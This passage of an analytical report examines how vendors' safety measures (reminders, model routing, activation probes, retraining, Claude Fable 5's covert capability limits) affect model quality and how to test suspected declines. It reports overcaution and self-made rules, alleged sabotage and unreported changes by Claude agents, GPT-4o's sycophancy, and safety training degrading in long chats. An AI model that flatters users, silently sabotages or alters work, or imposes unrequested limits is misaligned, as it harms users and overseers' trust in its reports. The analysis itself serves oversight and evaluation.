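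This is one critic's account, and it doesn't measure how often the tone changed. But the effect is plausible, because a reminder about psychosis also gives the model evidence about what kind of conversation it is in. A novelist a hundred messages into an edit gets the same reminder as someone experiencing a delusion. The reminder is itself a harmless text that can change the model's answers, and the user didn't write it.

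Tracing such a change to its cause is difficult even for the vendor. In May 2026, Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* reported that nobody, Anthropic included, seemed to fully understand why Claude kept doing this. A reminder about wellbeing is a plausible cause, but nobody has established a link.

Vendors also use the main system prompt for quick repairs. Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that the underlying model had got worse in some ways at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, updates to the system prompt on claude.ai largely fixed the problem, and Anthropic planned to address it in training for later models. But according to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, updates to this prompt don't apply to the API, which developers use to build Claude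 into their own products, so those products ran on the same weights without the repair unless their developers wrote one.

In September 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which Willison describes as addressing a common complaint. Another added instruction was to keep answers and caveats brief. Either instruction can make Claude seem like a different model to a regular user even if the weights are the same.

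### A different model for some messages

After cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

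The training's effect on the answers weakens, although the weights stay the same. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened and didn't say whether instructions losing their influence, role-playing or something else caused it.

A week later, OpenAI announced a workaround in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). When its software detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

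Testing of the switch between models began in late September. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch is temporary and applies to single messages, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder noted is much broader than acute distress. Users also identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" among the models receiving their messages.

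Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying customers were furious about the routing, which they could not turn off and often couldn't detect. One user complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater". Nield accepts that OpenAI has a responsibility to vulnerable users, but compares the adults' experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on.

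Routing discards the first model's activations, since the second model computes its own. But it keeps the text, including every earlier reply, so text that shifted the first model could also shift the second. Routing may still help after the default model takes over again, because that model processes the safer model's answer as one of its own earlier lines. Inserted lines affected Gemma much as its own did, so one careful reply might steady the next few, similar to the anchoring message in *ContextEcho*, though this is a guess about ChatGPT.

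### Filters and probes

Anthropic and Google now use probes that read model activations in their products, so research on internal states affects ordinary users in at least this way. A filter can stop a harmful answer without making the model itself more stable.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the text going into and coming out of Claude. They blocked 95 percent of the attacks that would have got past Claude's own training, but raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the January 2026 replacement, in which a linear probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flagged exchange only goes on to a more accurate stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier.

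Suppose the probe wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly blocks one in 100 of those. Users would then see a wrongful refusal in only

$$0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005 = 0.05\%$$

of harmless exchanges. Those error rates are invented, but 0.05 percent is also the refusal rate that Anthropic measured during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It puts the extra computing cost at about 1 percent.

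Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. In 198,000 attempts, its testers found one high-risk vulnerability. This is good evidence that the system as a whole is effective, but it doesn't show how much the probe contributes.

Google's experience suggests more caution about probes, especially in long conversations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. Part of the problem is dilution. Consider a prompt of 1,000 tokens in which ten consecutive tokens ask for an attack and score 5 each, while the other 990 score −1. A probe that averages over the whole prompt gives

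$$\frac{10 \times 5 + 990 \times (-1)}{1000} = -0.94$$

and classifies it as harmless. A probe that averages over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result gives 5, and catches it.

Designs of this second kind helped with long inputs, although they also needed varied training data. The best results came from having the probe decide the clear cases and pass about 8 percent of prompts to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the probes now running in the public version of Gemini. They also found that their techniques didn't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

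Both companies built these probes to detect dangerous requests, which the service then blocks or passes to another system. Neither built them to detect persona drift or to make the model's answers more consistent, so they would not flag a soothing passage that made Claude worse at finding bugs.

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with broad classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, which flagged many requests by mistake. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a flagged request goes to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that something like 5 percent of a typical user's queries were flagged. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch settings "a little too trigger-happy".

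In Anthropic's own testing, Fable's safeguards lowered its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures command-line work. The safeguards interrupted 20.9 percent of the trials, which Opus 4.8 then finished. Fable scored 84.3 percent, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights without those safeguards, scored 88.0 percent. In the weeks after launch, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses. It said it had started with a very broad classifier because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

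### Retraining

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version of GPT-5 retrained for conversations about mental health. More than 170 clinicians helped write ideal answers, rate replies and advise on the approach, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table shows how often the old and new versions behaved as OpenAI wanted in difficult test conversations, as judged by automated graders.

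| Conversations about | August version | October version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI trained and tested the model against its own definitions of good behaviour, so one would expect large gains. Human experts found a smaller improvement, with 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o, an older model, though they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI also estimates that undesired answers fell by 65 to 80 percent in real use, but it had introduced routing and other safeguards around the same time, so retraining may not explain the whole drop.

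OpenAI responded to its August statement by testing its models on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimates that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable, and reports that the October model's safety held up better as conversations got longer. This is the best public evidence that a vendor has reduced a weakness specific to long conversations. But it concerns requests about self-harm, and doesn't show whether the model's general character or its skill at unrelated tasks also became more stable.

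The new training deliberately makes ChatGPT less of a companion. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and the reply gently encourages them to value human contact. Some users will find this less warm, but the announcement includes ratings only from clinicians and none from users.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT receives them in later conversations when they bear on a serious safety concern. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries in everyday chats.

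Together with further training, these updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. The tests used conversations designed to be difficult.

Starting a new chat normally undoes a shift in the model's internal state, but a safety summary carries a little of the old conversation into the new one. That is intended in the rare cases where summaries are used, but any mistakes in a summary would carry over too. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

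### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card that it might steer the product's activations without telling the user. The launch post left out this safeguard. It listed classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train another model), and promised to tell users whenever one of these classifiers moved their request to Opus 4.8.

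This safeguard applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage. Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The last method trains only a small number of the model's weights. Users would not see these changes. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

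Anthropic made this change to reduce a capable model's usefulness for one kind of work, not to repair an unstable model or correct persona drift.

The card doesn't show how much steering Anthropic used. The methods it lists after "such as" are examples, and Anthropic gave a single combined figure of 0.03 percent for all the methods. In the revised card, Anthropic says only that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could describe steering or a change to the prompt.

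Anthropic set the limit because Fable could speed up other developers who build similarly dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies it worried about most were the most likely to ignore them.

Anthropic gave a different reason for hiding the limit. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so making one robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and with very few false positives.

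This argument has merit. Automated attacks often work by trying thousands of variations and keeping those that get through. Attackers who are notified that a request was blocked know to discard that variation, but if the model instead gives a slightly worse answer, it is much harder for them to tell whether the variation worked. However, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the same argument would apply to cyberattacks, where Anthropic chose to notify users.

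Researchers objected within hours, partly because a user who got a weak answer could no longer tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake. People couldn't report false positives they couldn't see, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier classifiers. The limits were also vaguely defined. Much safety research involves training models or studying their internals, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes researchers who hesitated to use Fable because they couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger the limits.

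Others objected to the limit itself. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety had been hype meant to justify monopolistic behaviour.

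The blogger thezvi was more sympathetic and accepted that a company may refuse to help its competitors, but argued that Anthropic had tried to affect as few people as possible and achieved the opposite. In thezvi's view, suspicion of sabotage on 3 percent of queries does more harm than visibly sending ten times as many requests to a weaker model. I think the critics were right about this. A hidden limit on three requests in 10,000 gives everyone doing similar work a reason to doubt the answers they get, and Anthropic can't reassure them individually without revealing what triggers the limit.

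Anthropic quickly reversed the policy. On 10 June, the day after the launch, it told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, and that developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. By 11 June, it had rewritten the system card. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

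Anthropic warned that making the safeguards visible would lead them to flag more harmless requests, because the new classifiers had to be broader to resist probing. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The commenter said the work was good and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

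According to the revised card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures similar to the "answer thrashing" Anthropic had seen in training. Anthropic tracked the problem with probes for distress and other measures, and found that the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without the safeguards. It doesn't say which method caused the failures, and a measure of distress might not detect a modest loss of quality in ordinary work. Still, Anthropic found that changing a running model to weaken one skill could disrupt its reasoning more generally.

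### Has any vendor fixed the problem with harmless text?

None of these measures targets harmless passages that shift a model's internal state, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't present any of them as a fix for that. None of them is activation capping, which Anthropic has presented as research. Anthropic also steers its models in tests before release, for example by suppressing their internal representation of being evaluated, but that doesn't mean it steers the versions customers use.

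The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no product uses capping, because vendors don't announce everything they do. Anthropic, for example, mentioned steering in Fable 5 only in the system card. Training may also have reduced such shifts in some models as a side effect, which might explain GPT-6's steady tone in *ContextEcho*.

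## Do the fixes make models worse, or only make them seem worse?

When people say an update made a model worse, they may be describing lost ability, changed behaviour or a change in their own expectations. Suppose a coding assistant used to solve 80 of 100 tasks and now solves 77. If no prompt gets it to solve the three it now misses, it has lost ability. If it refuses those three, or solves them only when the user asks for step-by-step reasoning, its behaviour has changed. In both cases, its measured quality (its performance on a fixed set of tasks with stated scoring) has fallen by three points. If it still solves 80 but its users have moved on to harder tasks, only its apparent quality (how good it seems to them) has fallen.

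The best-documented declines in model quality were real. Software bugs and product decisions caused them, and none came from an attempt to hold a model's internal state steady. Safety measures do make models worse in some ways, mainly by causing them to refuse harmless requests, but complaints are a poor guide to how much worse.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the study, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4 did far worse in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save money, which OpenAI denied, and they took the study as proof.

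But Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100 percent and one that always answers "composite" scores 0, even if neither can tell whether a number is prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. They concluded that the study gave no evidence of lost ability.

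Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly 99 percent of the numbers composite, so its score was no better than guessing.

The March score of 84 percent looks like real skill, but it may not be. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67.4 percent of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that looked only at the last digit, and called every other number prime, would score

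$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 100\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 67.4\% = 83.7\%$$

which is almost exactly what GPT-4 scored. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way. Chen and colleagues read eight of its March answers and found the logic mostly sound. In the one for 19,997, though, it listed the primes up to 139 and then declared that none of them divides the number, without showing any division.

Their second mathematics task is better evidence that something changed. The models had to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval, meaning numbers that eventually reach 1 if you keep replacing them with the sum of their squared digits. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent. An instruction to reason step by step had added 56.6 percentage points in March, but it added only 3.2 in June, because GPT-4 no longer followed it and gave only an answer. Its average reply shrank from about 2,164 characters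 to 10. Subtracting these gains from the overall accuracies gives the accuracy without the instruction, which was 27.0 percent in March and 32.0 percent in June. So the June version was no worse at answering immediately, and the whole drop occurred because it stopped writing out the steps.

That suggests the model's behaviour changed, although nobody showed that a different prompt would have restored the March score. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction does little to help a user whose prompts have stopped working.

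The coding result has a similar explanation. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. The June version had started adding text around its code, and the test marked those answers as failures without checking whether the code was correct. A person could copy out the code, but an application that ran the whole reply as code would have broken.

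### An update that users preferred

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had done well in A/B tests, which compare how different users react to different versions. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well. The testers were told to look at tone and style, but weren't told to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its other training signals. OpenAI's first explanation, reposted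 in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

A thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time. Someone praised for a plan to quit their job may give a thumbs-up right away and regret the advice a month later. In this case, the model seemed better in tests while its advice got worse, and the public complained about flattery only after the release.

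The same problem affects how people judge a fix. A model that stops flattering its users, or encourages them to talk to friends, might well lose an A/B test against its predecessor, and some of its users will say it has become cold or stupid. They may be right about the tone, but their complaints don't show whether the model got worse at arithmetic or code.

### Three bugs in August 2025

Complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, Willison (2025) notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, but in August 2025 Claude's users were right. Anthropic first confirmed that a faulty software rollout had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. In September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gave a fuller account:

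| Bug | Period | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September, later on some platforms | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers meant for much longer texts |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Unlikely tokens got high probabilities, such as Thai characters in an English answer |
| Dropped tokens | Late August to 12 September | The likeliest next token sometimes vanished from the choices |

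Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. At first the routing bug affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August misrouted far more traffic. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

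A fault that affects a small share of requests can reach many people because each person sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8 percent chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 would have a 30 percent chance of at least one bad reply. But the routing was "sticky", meaning a user sent to a wrong server tended to stay there, so some people got many bad replies in a week while others saw nothing unusual.

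An average score can hide misrouting that affects few requests. Suppose a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to succeed (an invented figure). If 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted, the success rate would fall by 0.16 points, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. At 16 percent, it would fall by 3.2 points. Anthropic admits that its evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where things had gone wrong.

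The dropped-token bug shows that a product can give wrong answers even when the model's weights and activations are correct. Some steps of the computation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. When Anthropic fixed this, it removed an older workaround and exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens. Suppose the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.90 and two wrong words 0.06 and 0.04. If the software loses "Austin", it rescales the other two to 0.60 and 0.40 and picks one of them. Whether the fault appeared depended on things like which operations ran just before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

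### Three product changes in spring 2026

The next episode lasted longer and involved decisions as well as bugs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes:

| Change | In effect | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
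| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic cut the default effort level because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It announced the change in the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. An AMD senior director wrote that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering any more. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post that explained how to change the setting. It published its full account on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that by then some customers had cancelled and others said the company had "gaslit" them.

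The second change was supposed to save money on sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it deleted that reasoning again on every later turn. Claude could still see which edits it had made but not why it had made them, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

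The brevity instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. It passed several weeks of testing. After complaints accumulated, Anthropic deleted lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

That 3 percent is the only figure Anthropic gives for the size of any effect. It says medium effort led to "slightly lower intelligence" in its own tests, and it gives no figure for the effect of deleting reasoning, which may well have done the most damage to the sessions it affected.

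Outside measurements don't settle whether the models got worse. The head of the security firm TrustedSec spoke of a 47 percent drop in code quality, a figure that combines defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nolan also cites tests by the company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1, 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and about 30 percent for OpenAI's models. The gap with OpenAI may be a good reason to choose another product, but the rates are nearly the same across the Claude versions, so they don't show a sudden decline.

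Willison (2026) stresses in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models themselves did not cause the problem. Anthropic's API runs the same weights and was never affected, so anyone who had run the same tasks through Claude Code and the API in late March could have traced the fault to Claude Code's software.

None of the six causes was an attempt to repair the model's internal state. The caching bug and the brevity instruction changed that state because they changed the text the model computed it from. The brevity instruction only asked for shorter messages, but it made Claude worse at coding, and weeks of testing did not reveal the problem.

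Axios also raises the possibility of habituation, in which people get used to something impressive and start to notice its flaws. That probably affected some users, but it can't explain a drop that Anthropic reproduced by adding and removing one instruction.

### What safety measures cost

The clearest figures for refusals come from filters. Anthropic's newer classifiers, for example, refuse 0.05 percent of harmless requests. These refusals hurt users but don't make the model less capable.

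Retraining can have a much larger effect on a model's willingness to answer. Chen and colleagues found that by June 2023 GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys. It answered 5 percent of the sensitive questions that month, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 percent to 8, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*. Whether refusing more often makes a model worse depends on the questions. Safety training is meant to make models refuse to help with crimes, so a useful measure of over-refusal has to count only requests that deserve an answer, which a response rate alone doesn't do.

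Training for one purpose can also lower performance on something unrelated. In July 2023, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4 might do worse on some tasks even though most of its metrics had improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. To isolate safety training's effect on performance, one would compare the same model just before and just after that training. Outsiders can't do this with closed models. With open-weight models, they can often compare the base version with the finished assistant, but post-training teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse, so gains from instruction training can hide losses from refusal training.

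In one recent case, Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5.2 during training so that it would not advance in skills that could speed up AI development, such as writing the low-level code that runs models on specialised chips. In those areas it performs about as well as the less capable Opus 5.5, according to the launch announcement quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026). Anthropic says that ordinary coding and machine-learning research did not suffer. Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on benchmarks of AI development. Users who find it weak at that work are noticing a real limitation, which Anthropic disclosed.

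The complaints of 2026 are harder to weigh. Grush, a technology journalist, asked Claude Sonnet 5 to help with a story in which aliens present evidence against some religious claims, and it refused even after several explanations. Given the same prompts in a new conversation, it wrote the scenario without objecting. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) calls this inconsistency the real problem and suspects that Anthropic had made its guardrails stricter. But one refusal and one success are compatible with almost any refusal rate. If Sonnet 5 refused this request half the time, two attempts would give one of each in 50 percent of cases, and if it refused a tenth of the time, they would do so in 18 percent. To show that refusals had increased, Grush would have needed many attempts on both an older and a newer model.

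Readers of the article could vote on whether they had noticed the same thing. Of the 168 who voted, 36 percent said that Claude had become far too preachy, 14 percent had run into it once or twice, and 39 percent reported no problems. People who click on an article about Claude getting worse are not a random sample of its users.

Google's Gemini app drew similar complaints after an update in late August 2026. Users said it blocked harmless fiction and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. Reviews posted after the update gave the app an average of 3.86 stars on the Play Store, down from 4.66, according to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an unsigned blog post that relies on user reports and a figure from an app-tracking site. A drop that large suggests that many people were unhappy,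 but angry users are more likely to leave a review, and a star rating doesn't measure how many harmless requests the app refused.

Some users saw Gemini's answers disappear while it was still writing them. Models normally refuse at the start of an answer, so this looks more like a separate filter deleting the text than the model refusing to write it.

### Accusations of sabotage

In November 2026, complaints about Claude became more serious, with some users accusing it of sabotage. On 24 November, Pietro Schirano, who says he once did contract work for Anthropic, wrote that Claude will "try to sabotage the work at every stage" if you use it for machine-learning research. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, said that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. Pearl (2026) collects these accusations in *One AI Company’s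 ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*.

Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus wrote that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while serving them and has not trained Claude to sabotage work. Some of the reports looked to him like "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them. Users can ask Claude to list those rules and delete them.

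Breunig, who writes about AI development, has a third explanation. Companies train agents to work without constantly asking questions, so the agents make many decisions that nobody reviews. A user who later disagrees with one of these decisions sees incompetence or malice. In some unusual experiments Breunig ran, a passing remark could lead Claude to change several variables before the next run without mentioning it. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved this. Breunig had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and says that even models with their guardrails removed behave this way, which is evidence against Anthropic's policy being the cause.

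The public evidence is thin. When Breunig wrote on 27 November, the accusers had posted screenshots and descriptions but no complete logs and no experiment that others could repeat. Some also offered Claude's own admissions, which prove very little because a model will usually apologise to an angry user even if it did nothing wrong. Claude's answers in the company's favour also prove very little. During the spring complaints, an analyst asked Claude whether Anthropic had weakened it, and Claude confidently replied that the most extreme version of the story was overstated.

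Still, if Kozloski's description is accurate, an agent agreed to a policy, then removed it without reporting the change. That is a fault whatever one calls it, even for readers who are glad the feature failed. There is also a precedent for the suspicion, since Anthropic had planned hidden limits on Fable 5 before backing down in June, as Goldman reported.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations. If the cause is a deliberate limit on AI research, the problem should appear in short tasks as well as long ones, but rarely with other subjects. If Claude is following its own rules too rigidly, the problem should grow with the length of the task and shrink once the user has Claude delete those rules. If agents in general are too proactive, other companies' models should make about as many unrequested changes to the same project.

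### How to test a suspected decline

A good test starts before anything has gone wrong, because the old version may not be available later. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions only because OpenAI still offered both through its API, where it kept dated versions for just a few months. Users of a chat app usually can't choose a dated version, so they have to save a set of prompts and answers while they are happy with the product.

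The prompts should resemble the work that matters, and the right answers should vary, unlike in a test where all 500 numbers are prime. In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed three general hazards: the result may depend on the exact wording of the prompt, the test may not measure what it is meant to measure, and the model may have seen the questions in training. Wording each question in several ways helps with the first, and keeping the questions private helps with the third.

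Most home-made tests are also far too small. To detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with different prompts for each version, the number needed per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. For a drop from 80 to 77 percent,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.1771)}{0.0009} \approx 2{,}900$$

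With 300 prompts per version, the chance of detecting that drop is only about 14 percent. A collapse is much easier to detect. By the formula, 28 prompts are enough to detect a fall from 84 to 51 percent, as in the prime-number test.

Testing both versions on the same prompts reduces the number needed, because questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. If 8 percent of answers change from right to wrong and 5 percent change from wrong to right, accuracy again falls by 3 points, and about 1,100 prompts are enough to detect the fall. This saving disappears if the two versions fail on very different questions.

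Repeated runs are necessary too, but they can't replace a variety of prompts. If half of the variation in correctness comes from differences between prompts, then 100 prompts with 30 runs each give 3,000 answers that are worth only about as much as

$$\frac{3000}{1 + 29 \times 0.5} \approx 194$$

independent ones.

Serving software also adds variation. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips and sells it through several platforms. At its peak in August 2025, the routing bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, 0.18 percent on Amazon's and under 0.0004 percent on Google's. Lu and colleagues found that open-weight models also vary when the serving program changes.

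A tester needs to know how much the score moves when nothing has changed, and can find out by testing one version on several days. Suppose its true score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the tester measures the old version on one day and the new one on another, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points from this variation alone, even with a million prompts. Spreading each measurement over five days cuts that to about 0.6 points.

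Tone and helpfulness have no answer key, so people have to compare answers in shuffled order without knowing which version wrote them. If someone who insists that the new version is worse prefers the old one in 60 of 100 such pairs, guessing would favor the old one at least that often in about 3 percent of cases. If the split is 52 to 48, the difference may be too small for that person to notice, or they may have perceived one only because they expected it. Blind comparison would not have caught the flattering GPT-4o, however, because people liked its answers, so a separate check has to establish whether the answers are correct and the advice is sound.

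When a scored test shows a drop, the next step is to try to recover the lost points by asking explicitly for reasoning, rephrasing the refused requests, raising the effort setting and running the same tasks through the API. Any points recovered this way were lost because of the model's behaviour or the product's software. The rest may reflect lost ability, although a better prompt might still recover them.

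### Detecting silent changes

It is easier to tell that a model has changed than whether it got worse. Chen and colleagues measured mismatch, the share of prompts on which two versions give different final answers. On the happy-number task, mismatch was 67.6 percent for GPT-4 and 77.2 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by only about 18 points, so most of the changes in its answers didn't affect its score.

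Mismatch rates also need a baseline. Suppose a model's answers disagree on 10 percent of prompts when it is asked twice in an hour, and its current answers disagree with last month's on 25 percent. Something has probably changed, but the tester still has to score the answers to learn whether they got worse for users.

ChatLog, an early public tracker, automatically recorded ChatGPT's answers over time. Most shifts on common benchmarks were small, under 5 percent. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' replies, so Narayanan and Kapoor could quickly check the prime-number result. Ordinary leaderboards are less useful for tracking changes, because a score from the day of release doesn't reflect what the vendor changed a month later.

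Vendors can do this much better than outsiders because they know when each change went live. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use, but the caching bug and the brevity instruction still reached customers the following spring. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and to release risky changes gradually, but it has not promised to publish the results.
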